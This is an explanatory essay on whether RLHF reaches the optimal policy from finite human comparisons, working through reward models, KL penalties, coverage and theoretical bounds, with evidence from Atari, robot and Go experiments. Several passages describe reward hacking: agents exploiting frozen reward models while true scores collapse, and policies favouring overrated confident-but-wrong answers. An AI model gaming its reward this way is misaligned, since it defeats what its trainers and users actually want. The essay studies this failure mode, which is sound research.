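# Does RLHF reach the optimal policy from finite preference data?

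## What the presumption says and what RLHF tries to optimise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score any answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits a 2017 paper by Christiano and co-workers with popularising the method in its present form. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it to prepare language models for release.

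Reinforcement learning, which is older and broader than RLHF, studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The system learns a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward. In chess or with a simulated robot, the designers specify the reward themselves, such as a win or a metre walked, so "optimal" has a clear meaning. RLHF has to infer the reward from a finite set of human comparisons, which raises the question of whether it can still reach the optimal policy.

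### The presumption and its neighbour

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reviews the economics, control theory and reinforcement learning from which RLHF grew, and collects the beliefs that came with the tools. It distinguishes assumptions, which some theoretical literature states explicitly, from presumptions, which are implicit in common practice whether or not anyone has argued for them. Presumption 1 reads, "Optimal solutions can be achieved with finite data in complex environments." It directly follows a list of deep reinforcement learning's successes in games and control, which Lambert, Gilbert and Zick think gave rise to the belief.

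Their Assumption 4 looks similar but is much weaker, because they assume only that reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions. It belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step in an environment with fixed rules.

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) that gives answers of exactly 100 tokens has 10^500 possible answers. Because that number is finite, some answer has the highest score under any fixed scoring rule, so Assumption 4 holds trivially. This does not show that anyone can find that answer, especially from only tens of thousands of comparisons.

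Just before stating the presumption, Lambert and colleagues write that models of human preference, unlike most reward functions, cannot return an explicit optimal behaviour. Taken literally, this goes too far, because a reward model is a function and has a highest-scoring answer. The problem is that people may not like that answer. Lambert explains this better in *Lecture 8* of his later course on RLHF, where he says that the field adopted reinforcement learning's optimisers without their convergence guarantees, which assume a single reward that somebody can write down.

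Lambert and colleagues ask two questions about the presumption: whether training in fact maximises the reward model's score, and whether it should. They also ask whether the score peaks at the same point in training as the model's accuracy on separate evaluations, and complain that RLHF papers often leave out the learning curves that would show this. Answering any of these questions requires stating precisely what RLHF maximises.

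### From comparisons to a score

Casper and colleagues break RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy, and stress that each step can fail by itself. A policy can turn out badly even when the reward model accurately reflects the raters' judgements.

Developers first collect feedback on a starting model, usually one trained on a large amount of text and then on example answers. They sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater judges which is better. The amount of data is modest. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and used 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

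Next, the comparisons have to become scores. Nearly everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that raters choose between two answers at random, with odds that depend on the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher.

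The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training minimises, over all the comparisons, the average of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 for a pair in which it trails by one point, so training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. (The formula in the 2023 paper by Lambert and colleagues swaps the two scores, which would train the model to favour rejected answers. Lambert's textbook gives the correct form.) Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, here or later, but multiplying the scores by a constant does matter, as will become clear when the penalty is introduced.

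If there is a true reward, a score that represents the human judgements exactly, enough comparisons will always recover it only if the raters behave as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. Casper and colleagues give a case where they do not. Raters always value answers of type A at 1. They value answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook what is good about them. B is worth at least 4 on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points. More comparisons would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Lambert's lecture has a longer list of such doubts, including that preferences drift, depend on framing, and can be circular. Where these problems are severe, there may be no true reward, and so no optimal policy for finite data to reach.

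### Reward minus a penalty

In the last step the developers could simply look for the policy with the highest expected score. They rarely do so with a learned reward model, because its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. Casper and colleagues cite early experiments in which language models trained without a restraint drifted into nonsense that scored well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for leaving the starting model:

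expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so lowering β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward.

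Developers have set β in different ways, which changes the objective they train for. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of the course that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy strayed further than the target and lowered it when the policy stayed closer. Later teams mostly settled on a small constant. In 2026 several dropped the KL penalty, including the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large open-weight models. Lambert connects this with agents that use tools and with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a program test and are harder to exploit than a reward model. When β is zero, the objective is the reward alone, and anything that keeps the policy near its starting point comes from the training procedure.

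### One action or many

Most RLHF implementations treat a whole answer as one action. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. The answer does not affect the next prompt. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. The prompt is the context, and the answer is like one pull of the lever on a slot machine, or one-armed bandit, which gives one payoff. Lambert and colleagues note that RLHF fits this description because it gives one reward per completed answer and does not discount later rewards.

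The bandit framing simplifies the theory a good deal, but it also narrows "optimal" to mean the best single reply. If a reply asks a clarifying question that makes the next turn of the conversation much better, its reward is still only the score the reward model assigns to that reply. Counting the later benefit requires modelling the conversation as a sequence of decisions.

We can also treat each token as an action. In the course's *Lecture 3*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends it. The reward model's score usually still arrives at the end, while the penalty is spread over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The solution is the same as when the whole answer is one action. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so without discounting,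 the token penalties add up to the penalty on the whole answer. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) relies on this equivalence.

The learning does change. A token-level algorithm has to work out which of several hundred choices led to the final score. If it receives informative rewards along the way, it can learn from fewer samples. In a toy example in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), with two possible tokens and answers of three tokens, a learner with token-by-token rewards needs at most four samples to identify the best of the eight possible answers. Standard RLHF data contain no such rewards, because raters judge finished answers.

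### The policy at the top of the objective

The penalised objective has an exact solution, the regularised optimum. For each answer to a given prompt,

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this distribution into the objective. For any policy at all, the objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the distribution in the formula. Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the formula describes the one and only maximum. A constant added to every reward disappears into Z. Doubling every reward, on the other hand, has the same effect as halving β.

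Three possible answers are enough to show how it behaves.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.72 and 0.05 × 7.39, or 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives the fourth column. Even a perfectly trained policy therefore gives the worst answer 40% of the time. The expected reward rises from 0.35 in the starting model to 0.81 at β = 1 and 1.38 at β = 0.5, compared with 2 for a policy that always gives C. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy's probability of giving C approaches 1.

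It settles there because C had some probability to begin with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that language models give almost every string of tokens a probability above zero, but that this probability can be extremely small. If C starts at one in a billion and A at 0.75, the regularised optimum at β = 0.5 gives C a probability of about two in a hundred million, and C overtakes B only once β falls below roughly 0.05. An algorithm that learns from answers it has sampled has a worse problem, because it would need to sample a billion answers on average to see C once.

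Response coverage is how readily a model produces an optimal answer when sampled. If the starting probability of that answer is 0.05, it takes twenty draws on average to see it, and good coverage means that few draws are enough. The theory of RLHF also uses "coverage" to mean data coverage, which is how well the collected comparisons inform the learner about the answers that the best policy would give. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measures data coverage with a coefficient, D². For any two candidate reward functions and any one answer, it divides their squared disagreement on that answer by their average squared disagreement on answers that the starting model gives. D² is the largest value this ratio can take over all pairs of functions and all answers. When D² is large, two reward functions can agree on nearly everything the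 raters saw and still differ greatly on some answer that the raters never saw.

Good data coverage does not require good response coverage. If the true reward were a weighted sum of a few measurable features of an answer, varied comparisons could determine the weights, and so the score of an answer that was never sampled. Response coverage can also be good when data coverage is poor, as when a model gives the best answer to a prompt half the time but the comparisons all concern other prompts. Zhao and colleagues introduce coverage as a model's ability to generate diverse responses, which is closer to response coverage, but then define D², which concerns reward functions.

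### Where the reward goes missing

The suboptimality of a trained policy is the expected true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained policy. It is the sum of three differences in expected true reward: between the best policy and the regularised optimum under the true reward, between that optimum and the regularised optimum under the reward model, and between the latter and the trained policy.

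The penalty reduces true reward by the gap between what the best policy earns and what the regularised optimum for the true reward earns. In the example above, this gap was 1.19 for β = 1 and 0.62 for β = 0.5. The gap is never negative, and it is at most β × log(1/p), where p is the starting probability of the best answer. This upper bound holds because the regularised optimum must do at least as well on the penalised objective as a policy that always gives the best answer. Response coverage therefore matters even with perfect optimisation. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a small enough β turns a guarantee about the penalised objective into one about the plain reward.

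The loss from reward-model error is the true reward given up by aiming for the reward model's optimum instead of the true one. In his textbook, Lambert separates two sources of this loss. Approximation error arises when the reward model cannot express the preferences, and estimation error arises when it fits its training data too closely. More comparisons reduce estimation error but do little to reduce approximation error. The loss also limits how far anyone can safely lower β. Overrating an answer by one point multiplies its odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

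The error from incomplete optimisation is the gap between the reward model's regularised optimum and the policy that training produces. Nobody can compute Z over 10^500 answers, so developers use approximate methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and raises the probability of those that scored highly.

This last shortfall can be negative. In the same three-answer example, suppose the scores 0, 1 and 2 are now the reward model's, and C is a confident, nicely formatted but wrong answer with a true reward of 0. The best policy now always gives B. Suppose also that β is 0.5 and that training stops early, when the probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

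| Policy | Expected true reward | Lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 1.00 | |
| Regularised optimum, true reward | 0.71 | 0.29 (penalty) |
| Regularised optimum, reward model | 0.35 | 0.36 (reward-model error) |
| Policy after an early stop | 0.39 | −0.04 (incomplete optimisation) |

The losses add up to 0.61, and finishing the job would have raised them to 0.65. Further training would have improved the score and harmed the answers, which is what the literature calls overoptimisation. This bears on the second question that Lambert and colleagues asked. Where the reward model has errors, maximising its score is not always desirable, and a worse optimiser can produce a better model. (Reward-model error can come out negative as well, though more by luck. A model that doubles every true score undoes half of the penalty.)

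Theorems about RLHF often cover only part of this ladder. Zhao and colleagues measure suboptimality on the penalised objective, relative to the regularised optimum, which leaves out the loss caused by the penalty. They also assume a "planning oracle" that returns the exact regularised optimum for any reward function, which excludes the loss from incomplete optimisation. Their guarantee covers learning from finite data, but a policy can satisfy it and still earn much less reward than the best policy. Nobody observes the separate rungs in deployed systems, because nobody has the true reward. Lambert calls it an open question which of these errors produces the failures that people notice in chat models.

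### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading, the presumption means that training reaches the optimum. Testing this requires a tolerance, because raters are noisy and no finite number of comparisons fixes the scores exactly. "Achieved" therefore has to mean that for any gap above zero, however small, some finite number of comparisons brings the policy within that gap of the optimum. Testing also requires specifying which optimum is meant, because a policy can be exactly at the regularised optimum for its reward model and still be far from the best policy, as in the third row of the table.

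The weak reading is that training improves on the starting model. In the first example, a policy at the β = 1 optimum satisfies this reading but not the strong one. It raises expected reward from the starting model's 0.35 to 0.81, which is still less than half the best policy's expected reward.

Many practitioners need only the weak reading. Lambert describes RLHF in practice as a way to raise performance on specific skills, and he favours reinforcement learning over simpler methods because its updates "generally help the model a lot", which is a claim about improvement. A company that wants next month's assistant to be better than this month's can accept a large, unknown gap from the optimal policy. The strong reading matters to people who want to reason from the reward to the behaviour. They might, for instance, predict that a model will do whatever scores highest, or conclude from a model's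 faults that the preference data must have been bad, on the assumption that training found the optimal policy.

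## Evidence from games and simulated robots

Reinforcement learning began with problems for which the presumption is close to true. Lambert and colleagues trace its methods back to dynamic programming, a technique from 1950s control theory. Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions, and somebody has written down what each action pays and where it leads. The value of a state is the total reward that the best policy can expect from there on, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γ^n, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

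value of a state = the highest, over its actions, of (expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state)

Value iteration solves the equation by repetition, using the rules rather than data. The computer starts with any guess for each state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, and uses the results as its new guesses. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.9 an error of 10 falls below 0.01 after 66 rounds. Picking the best action under these values then gives an optimal policy, or one very close to it.

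Q-learning does without the rules. It keeps a table with one number, Q, for every pair of a state and an action, and corrects the entry each time the learner tries that action:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α is a step size. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, the table converges to the correct values with probability one. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and mostly violates those conditions.

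| Condition | With a neural network and finite data |
|---|---|
| Every state-action pair has its own entry in a finite table | Fails: all states share the network's weights, so correcting one estimate alters others |
| The learner tries every action in every state without end | Fails: training stops, usually before the learner has seen most states |
| The step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on will do) | Usually fails: developers tend to keep α constant |
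| The rules and rewards stay the same | Fails when the opponent or the reward model is also learning |
| Rewards have a limit and γ is below 1 | Usually holds |

Sharing weights is the most serious problem for the proof, because an update is no longer guaranteed to shrink the largest error. In some very small examples, the estimates grow without limit. Even with a table, the estimates converge only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Later work gave bounds for finite data, but the amount of data needed grows with the size of the table.

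When a condition is broken, the theorem no longer applies, but the methods have often worked very well in practice. Lambert and colleagues list successes in backgammon, Atari games, Go, fast-moving robots and the control of fusion reactors. These tasks are all complex, and the learners had only finite data. But nobody knows the optimal policy for most of them, so the successes show only that the learned policies were good. Lambert and colleagues add that nobody has documented well why the methods succeed.

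### Comparisons in place of the reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised RLHF with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. They hid the reward from the agent and paid contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward model was trained on these comparisons while the policy trained on the model's scores. Contractors made 700 comparisons for each of eight robot tasks, such as hopping and balancing a pendulum, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, which took them between half an hour and five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues also ran a synthetic rater, a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward, and trained the same algorithms directly on the true reward as a benchmark.

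On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched the benchmark but was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, average performance was slightly above the benchmark, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded movements that usually come just before a reward, which makes the task easier to learn. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On the four-legged Ant robot, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the raters were told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

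These rewards were easy to learn. Each was a quadratic function of quantities such as position and speed, and Christiano and colleagues had removed the usual penalty on joint force because raters could not see that force in a video. Good data coverage takes few comparisons when the true reward is this simple and raters can see everything it depends on.

Atari games were harder. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or nearly matched the benchmark on BeamRider and Pong with 3,300 labels. They came close to it on Seaquest and Q\*bert but learned more slowly, and they never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human raters, the Q\*bert agent failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the benchmark. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so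 the benchmark agent could learn little from the true reward, whereas the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

In Enduro, the agent that learned from comparisons earned more true reward than the agent trained on the true reward itself, so the second agent was not optimal. Matching an agent trained on the true reward therefore does not show that a policy is optimal. The experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) make it possible to see how far short of optimal such an agent falls.

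Ibarz and colleagues used a neural-network version of Q-learning and first trained the agent to imitate games played by an expert tester. The agent then learned from 6,800 synthetic comparisons, plus some that a program generated by preferring the tester's clips to the agent's. They compared its average scores with those of a similar agent trained on the true reward. The last column below gives the tester's average, and the optimal policy must score at least that high.

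| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

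The agent with the true reward scored below the tester in five of the nine games, and the agent with the learned reward did so in six. Much of the shortfall is therefore unrelated to preferences, because the optimiser missed the best policy even when it had the correct reward and examples of better play. The strongest evidence that RLHF reaches the optimal policy comes from Pong, where a score of 19 is close to the maximum of 21.

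Ibarz and colleagues caution that the two agents did not learn on equal terms, since one received the true reward at every step and the other had feedback on less than 1% of what it did. The second agent was also limited by the labels themselves. Even a rater who never errs reveals the order of the clips but very little about the distances between them, because comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing it with a 100-point clip. This limitation shows in Seaquest, where the agent kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring rescued divers to the surface, which scores far more points.

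### Exploited reward models

In both projects the reward model kept learning from clips of the current policy (online training). To test how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly.

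This is overoptimisation, caused by poor data coverage. The comparisons covered the behaviour of earlier policies, and a new agent trained from scratch can find behaviour that no rater judged. When feedback continued during training, such exploits soon appeared in the clips and raters marked them down. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores fall for a while in some of those runs too, but they found lasting exploitation only when feedback was frozen. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies.

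So the same number of comparisons can be enough or far too few, depending on when developers collect them. The frozen setup is closer to standard RLHF for language models.

Human raters introduced a different kind of error, because their preferences did not always match the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit at the restart. Between 5% and 10% of human labels were also mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a good deal in Montezuma's Revenge. More comparisons would average out the mistakes but would not remove the raters' preference for hitting the ball.

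### Strong play and optimal play in Go

Go is probably the most impressive success of deep reinforcement learning, since programs that learn by playing against themselves are far stronger than any human. Optimal play is a higher standard because it secures the best result the rules allow against every opponent, including one designed to beat that particular player. Go has about 10^172 positions, so nobody can compute how far a program is from optimal play, but researchers can train an opponent to look for weaknesses.

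Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and could query its neural network but not read the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best humans, the adversary won 97.3% of games. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour of computation on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

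The adversary loses to amateurs and beats KataGo only by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even beat it after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. KataGo started that game in a winning position and still lost, so its play was far from optimal.

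Its developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this type. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the retrained program when the program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences by training fresh adversaries against each:

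- **More positions from known attacks.** KataGo's developers kept adding these to its training. A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 positions, with an unrelated trick that had cost 6% of KataGo's training computation.
- **An arms race.** Adversary and defender took turns to train for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one at 65,536 positions.
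- **A different kind of network.** A program built on a vision transformer, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, lost 78% of games at the same depth of search.

The condition that a learner must try every action in every state helps to explain these results. A program that plays only itself may hardly ever create the dangerous rings. A small amount of training on them was enough to stop the original attack, so missing experience was part of the problem. Yet each repaired program lost to variants of the attack that a human amateur would handle as easily as the original, which means that the networks also generalised poorly from the rings they had seen. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is at fault. They think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation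 as defending against them in their arms race.

KataGo's defeats show that a Go program can play better than any human without being optimal, but they can't be used to estimate how far a language model's reward falls below the optimum. An optimal Go player has to withstand the worst opponent, whereas the RLHF objective averages over prompts, so a policy that fails on one prompt in a million loses almost no expected reward.

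### Variation between runs

All these scores come from particular training runs, and deep reinforcement learning can produce quite different results when only the random seed changes. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's initial weights. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves (p = 0.0016). Because this was a single split, it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

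Details that papers seldom discussed also affected scores. Three published implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on HalfCheetah with networks of the same size. With PPO, a larger policy network lowered the average from 2,201 to −1,180.

Papers on deep reinforcement learning usually report three to ten runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game, and drew small samples from the results to imitate typical papers. The published medians were well off the values from 100 runs, and one pair of algorithms may have been ranked in the wrong order. They needed 50 to 100 runs to estimate a median reliably, more than most projects can run. Some papers had also reported the best score reached during training instead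 of the final one, and this alone made a bigger difference than the gaps between the algorithms.

A claim that a method reaches a score should therefore give the range of scores and the number of runs. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for the robots and three for Atari, but each of their curves for human raters comes from a single run. They also used HalfCheetah trained with TRPO, so the human-rater curve for that task, taken alone, could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain near-matches on all eight robot tasks.

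The spread also counts directly against the strong reading of the presumption. If training reliably reached the optimum, repeated runs would finish with nearly the same expected reward. When they finish far apart, at most the best of them can be optimal. (A later section takes up repeat runs on language models.)

### What carries over to language

Researchers could establish all this because games and simulators, unlike open-ended conversation, have a measurable true reward. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a bad score: the reward model fits its data poorly, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the raters make mistakes, or the raters want something other than the game's points. They could tell these apart by comparing the predicted reward with the game score, and the human raters with the synthetic rater.

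Two mechanisms from the game experiments are worth looking for in language models. A policy can exploit a frozen reward model even if that reward model came from a successful run. Starting behaviour also matters. Without demonstrations, the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because they never came across the rewarding behaviour. A pretrained language model has an advantage, since it can already produce sensible answers to many prompts. Measuring the size of these effects in language models requires experiments on language models, because the rewards, optimisers and starting points all differ from those in games.

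One of the 2017 experiments resembles conversation in that the researchers had no reward function for the task. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by giving 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour. The videos show it flipping repeatedly and landing upright, but nobody can tell from them how close its backflips were to the best possible ones.

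## Theory: learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Standard RLHF collects its comparisons before it trains the policy, so the policy can exploit errors in a frozen reward model, as some of the Atari agents did. Theorists have asked when this is unavoidable and how many comparisons would prevent it. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) answer both questions for a simple kind of reward by proving a performance guarantee for one method and a limit on how well any method can do.

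### Estimating a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues describe each answer to a prompt by d numbers, its features, and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

true reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + … + θ_d × feature d

The learner knows the features and must estimate the weights θ. In a language model, the features could be the numbers in the network's last layer, and the learner would train only the small layer on top that turns them into a score. Raters choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer's feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB.

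The learner picks the weights that make the n recorded choices most probable, which is the usual way to train a reward model. For each compared pair, these weights imply a gap between the rewards of the two answers, and so do the true weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

root-mean-square error of the estimated gaps ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails, C is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and γ is a number that shrinks as LB grows. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. (The published version has an extra term for directions in feature space that no comparison touches. With a suitable setting it changes the bound only by a constant factor.)

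This average runs over the pairs that raters compared, so a small error there doesn't guarantee a small error on the answers that the best policy would give. The link between the two is data coverage. Let x be the difference between the features of two compared answers, and let Σ be the average of the matrix xxᵀ over all comparisons. Let w be the average features of the best policy's answers minus the features of some reference answer, which the theory needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. The coverage coefficient is

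Λ = √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

If the estimated gaps have a root-mean-square error of e, the best policy's estimated lead over the reference answer can be wrong by at most Λe. Λ is small when many comparisons bear on that lead and infinite when none do. Zhao and colleagues' coefficient D² takes the worst case over all answers, whereas Λ covers only the best policy's answers.

### What pessimism guarantees

Instead of trusting the fitted weights, Zhu and colleagues keep every set of weights that is consistent with the error bound. They score each policy by its expected reward under the weights least favourable to it, and choose the policy whose low score is highest. This is pessimism, and it gives the following guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ:

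suboptimality ≤ C × Λ × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

With high probability, the true weights are among those kept, so no policy's low score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's low score is at least as high as the best policy's, so its true reward is also at least the best policy's low score. Its loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true reward and low score, which does not depend on uncertainty about any other policy.

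No other method could do much better. For any method there is a problem with coverage coefficient at most Λ on which its suboptimality is at least

C × Λ × √(d/n)

where C is another constant, d is above 6, Λ is at least 2, and n is at least a constant times dΛ². The proof uses d/3 prompts with three possible answers each. One of the answers is either slightly better or slightly worse than its rival, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve it. That leaves 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons per prompt to settle the matter. Since m noisy comparisons cannot reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√m, the learner often has to guess, and wrong guesses cost it about Λ√(d/n).

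Within this model, the strong reading of the presumption is correct for the pessimistic policy as long as Λ is finite. The optimum here is the highest true reward with no KL penalty. Getting ten times closer to it takes a hundred times as many comparisons, and so does staying equally close when Λ is ten times larger. The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the exact policy with the highest low score, so it leaves out the loss from incomplete optimisation.

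### A rarely compared answer

Most RLHF systems maximise the fitted reward itself. Zhu and colleagues show that this can fail for any number of comparisons n. Their example has one prompt, four answers (a1 to a4) and true reward weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Raters compare a1 with a2 in n − 1 cases and a2 with a3 once. They never see a4, the best answer.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a2 beats a3 | Lowest plausible reward |
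|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.46 | −0.9 or less |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.36 | −1.0 or less |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.10 | approaches 0.1 as n grows |

The many comparisons of a1 with a2 determine the second weight well, but the first weight depends entirely on the one comparison of a2 with a3. Although a2 is a full point worse than a3, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, an infinitely large lead for a2 fits the data best, so the estimate of the first weight rises until the limit on the length of the weight vector (B = 2 here) stops it at about 1.36. Both a1 and a2 have the first feature, and the policy picks a1, which is a full point worse than a4.

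The expected loss is therefore about 0.27 when n is large, and the theorem shows that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The written proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, but a slightly longer argument covers smaller numbers. Further comparisons of a1 with a2 cannot correct the first weight. The coverage coefficient for a4 stays close to 1, but the one for a1 grows roughly as √n, which cancels the benefit of the extra data.

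The pessimistic policy avoids a1 and a2 because the single comparison is also consistent with very low rewards for them. While n is small, it may choose a3, for a loss of only 0.1, but it chooses a4 once the low estimate for a4 rises above zero. No rater needs to have seen a4, because its features are exactly the difference between those of a1 and a2.

The dataset is contrived, since every additional comparison is between the same two answers. If even one comparison in a hundred were between a2 and a3, the fitted reward would converge and the ordinary policy would succeed too. But a language model has far more possible answers than anyone could compare, and maximising the reward tends to select answers that the reward model overrates. With ten bad answers like a2, each with its own feature and a single comparison, the chance that at least one wins its comparison by luck is 96%.

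### The cost of near-certain preferences

The term γ in the upper bounds is

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB))

This equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better answer wins when the reward gap is LB. As p approaches 1, each label carries less information about the size of the gap. Raters prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, and telling these two rates apart takes thousands of comparisons.

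The bound on the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², which is about 26 when LB is 1 and about 22,600 when LB is 5. The proof in Zhu and colleagues' appendix has 2LB rather than LB in the exponents, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. This makes 1/γ² about 91 when LB is 1 and about 485 million when LB is 5.

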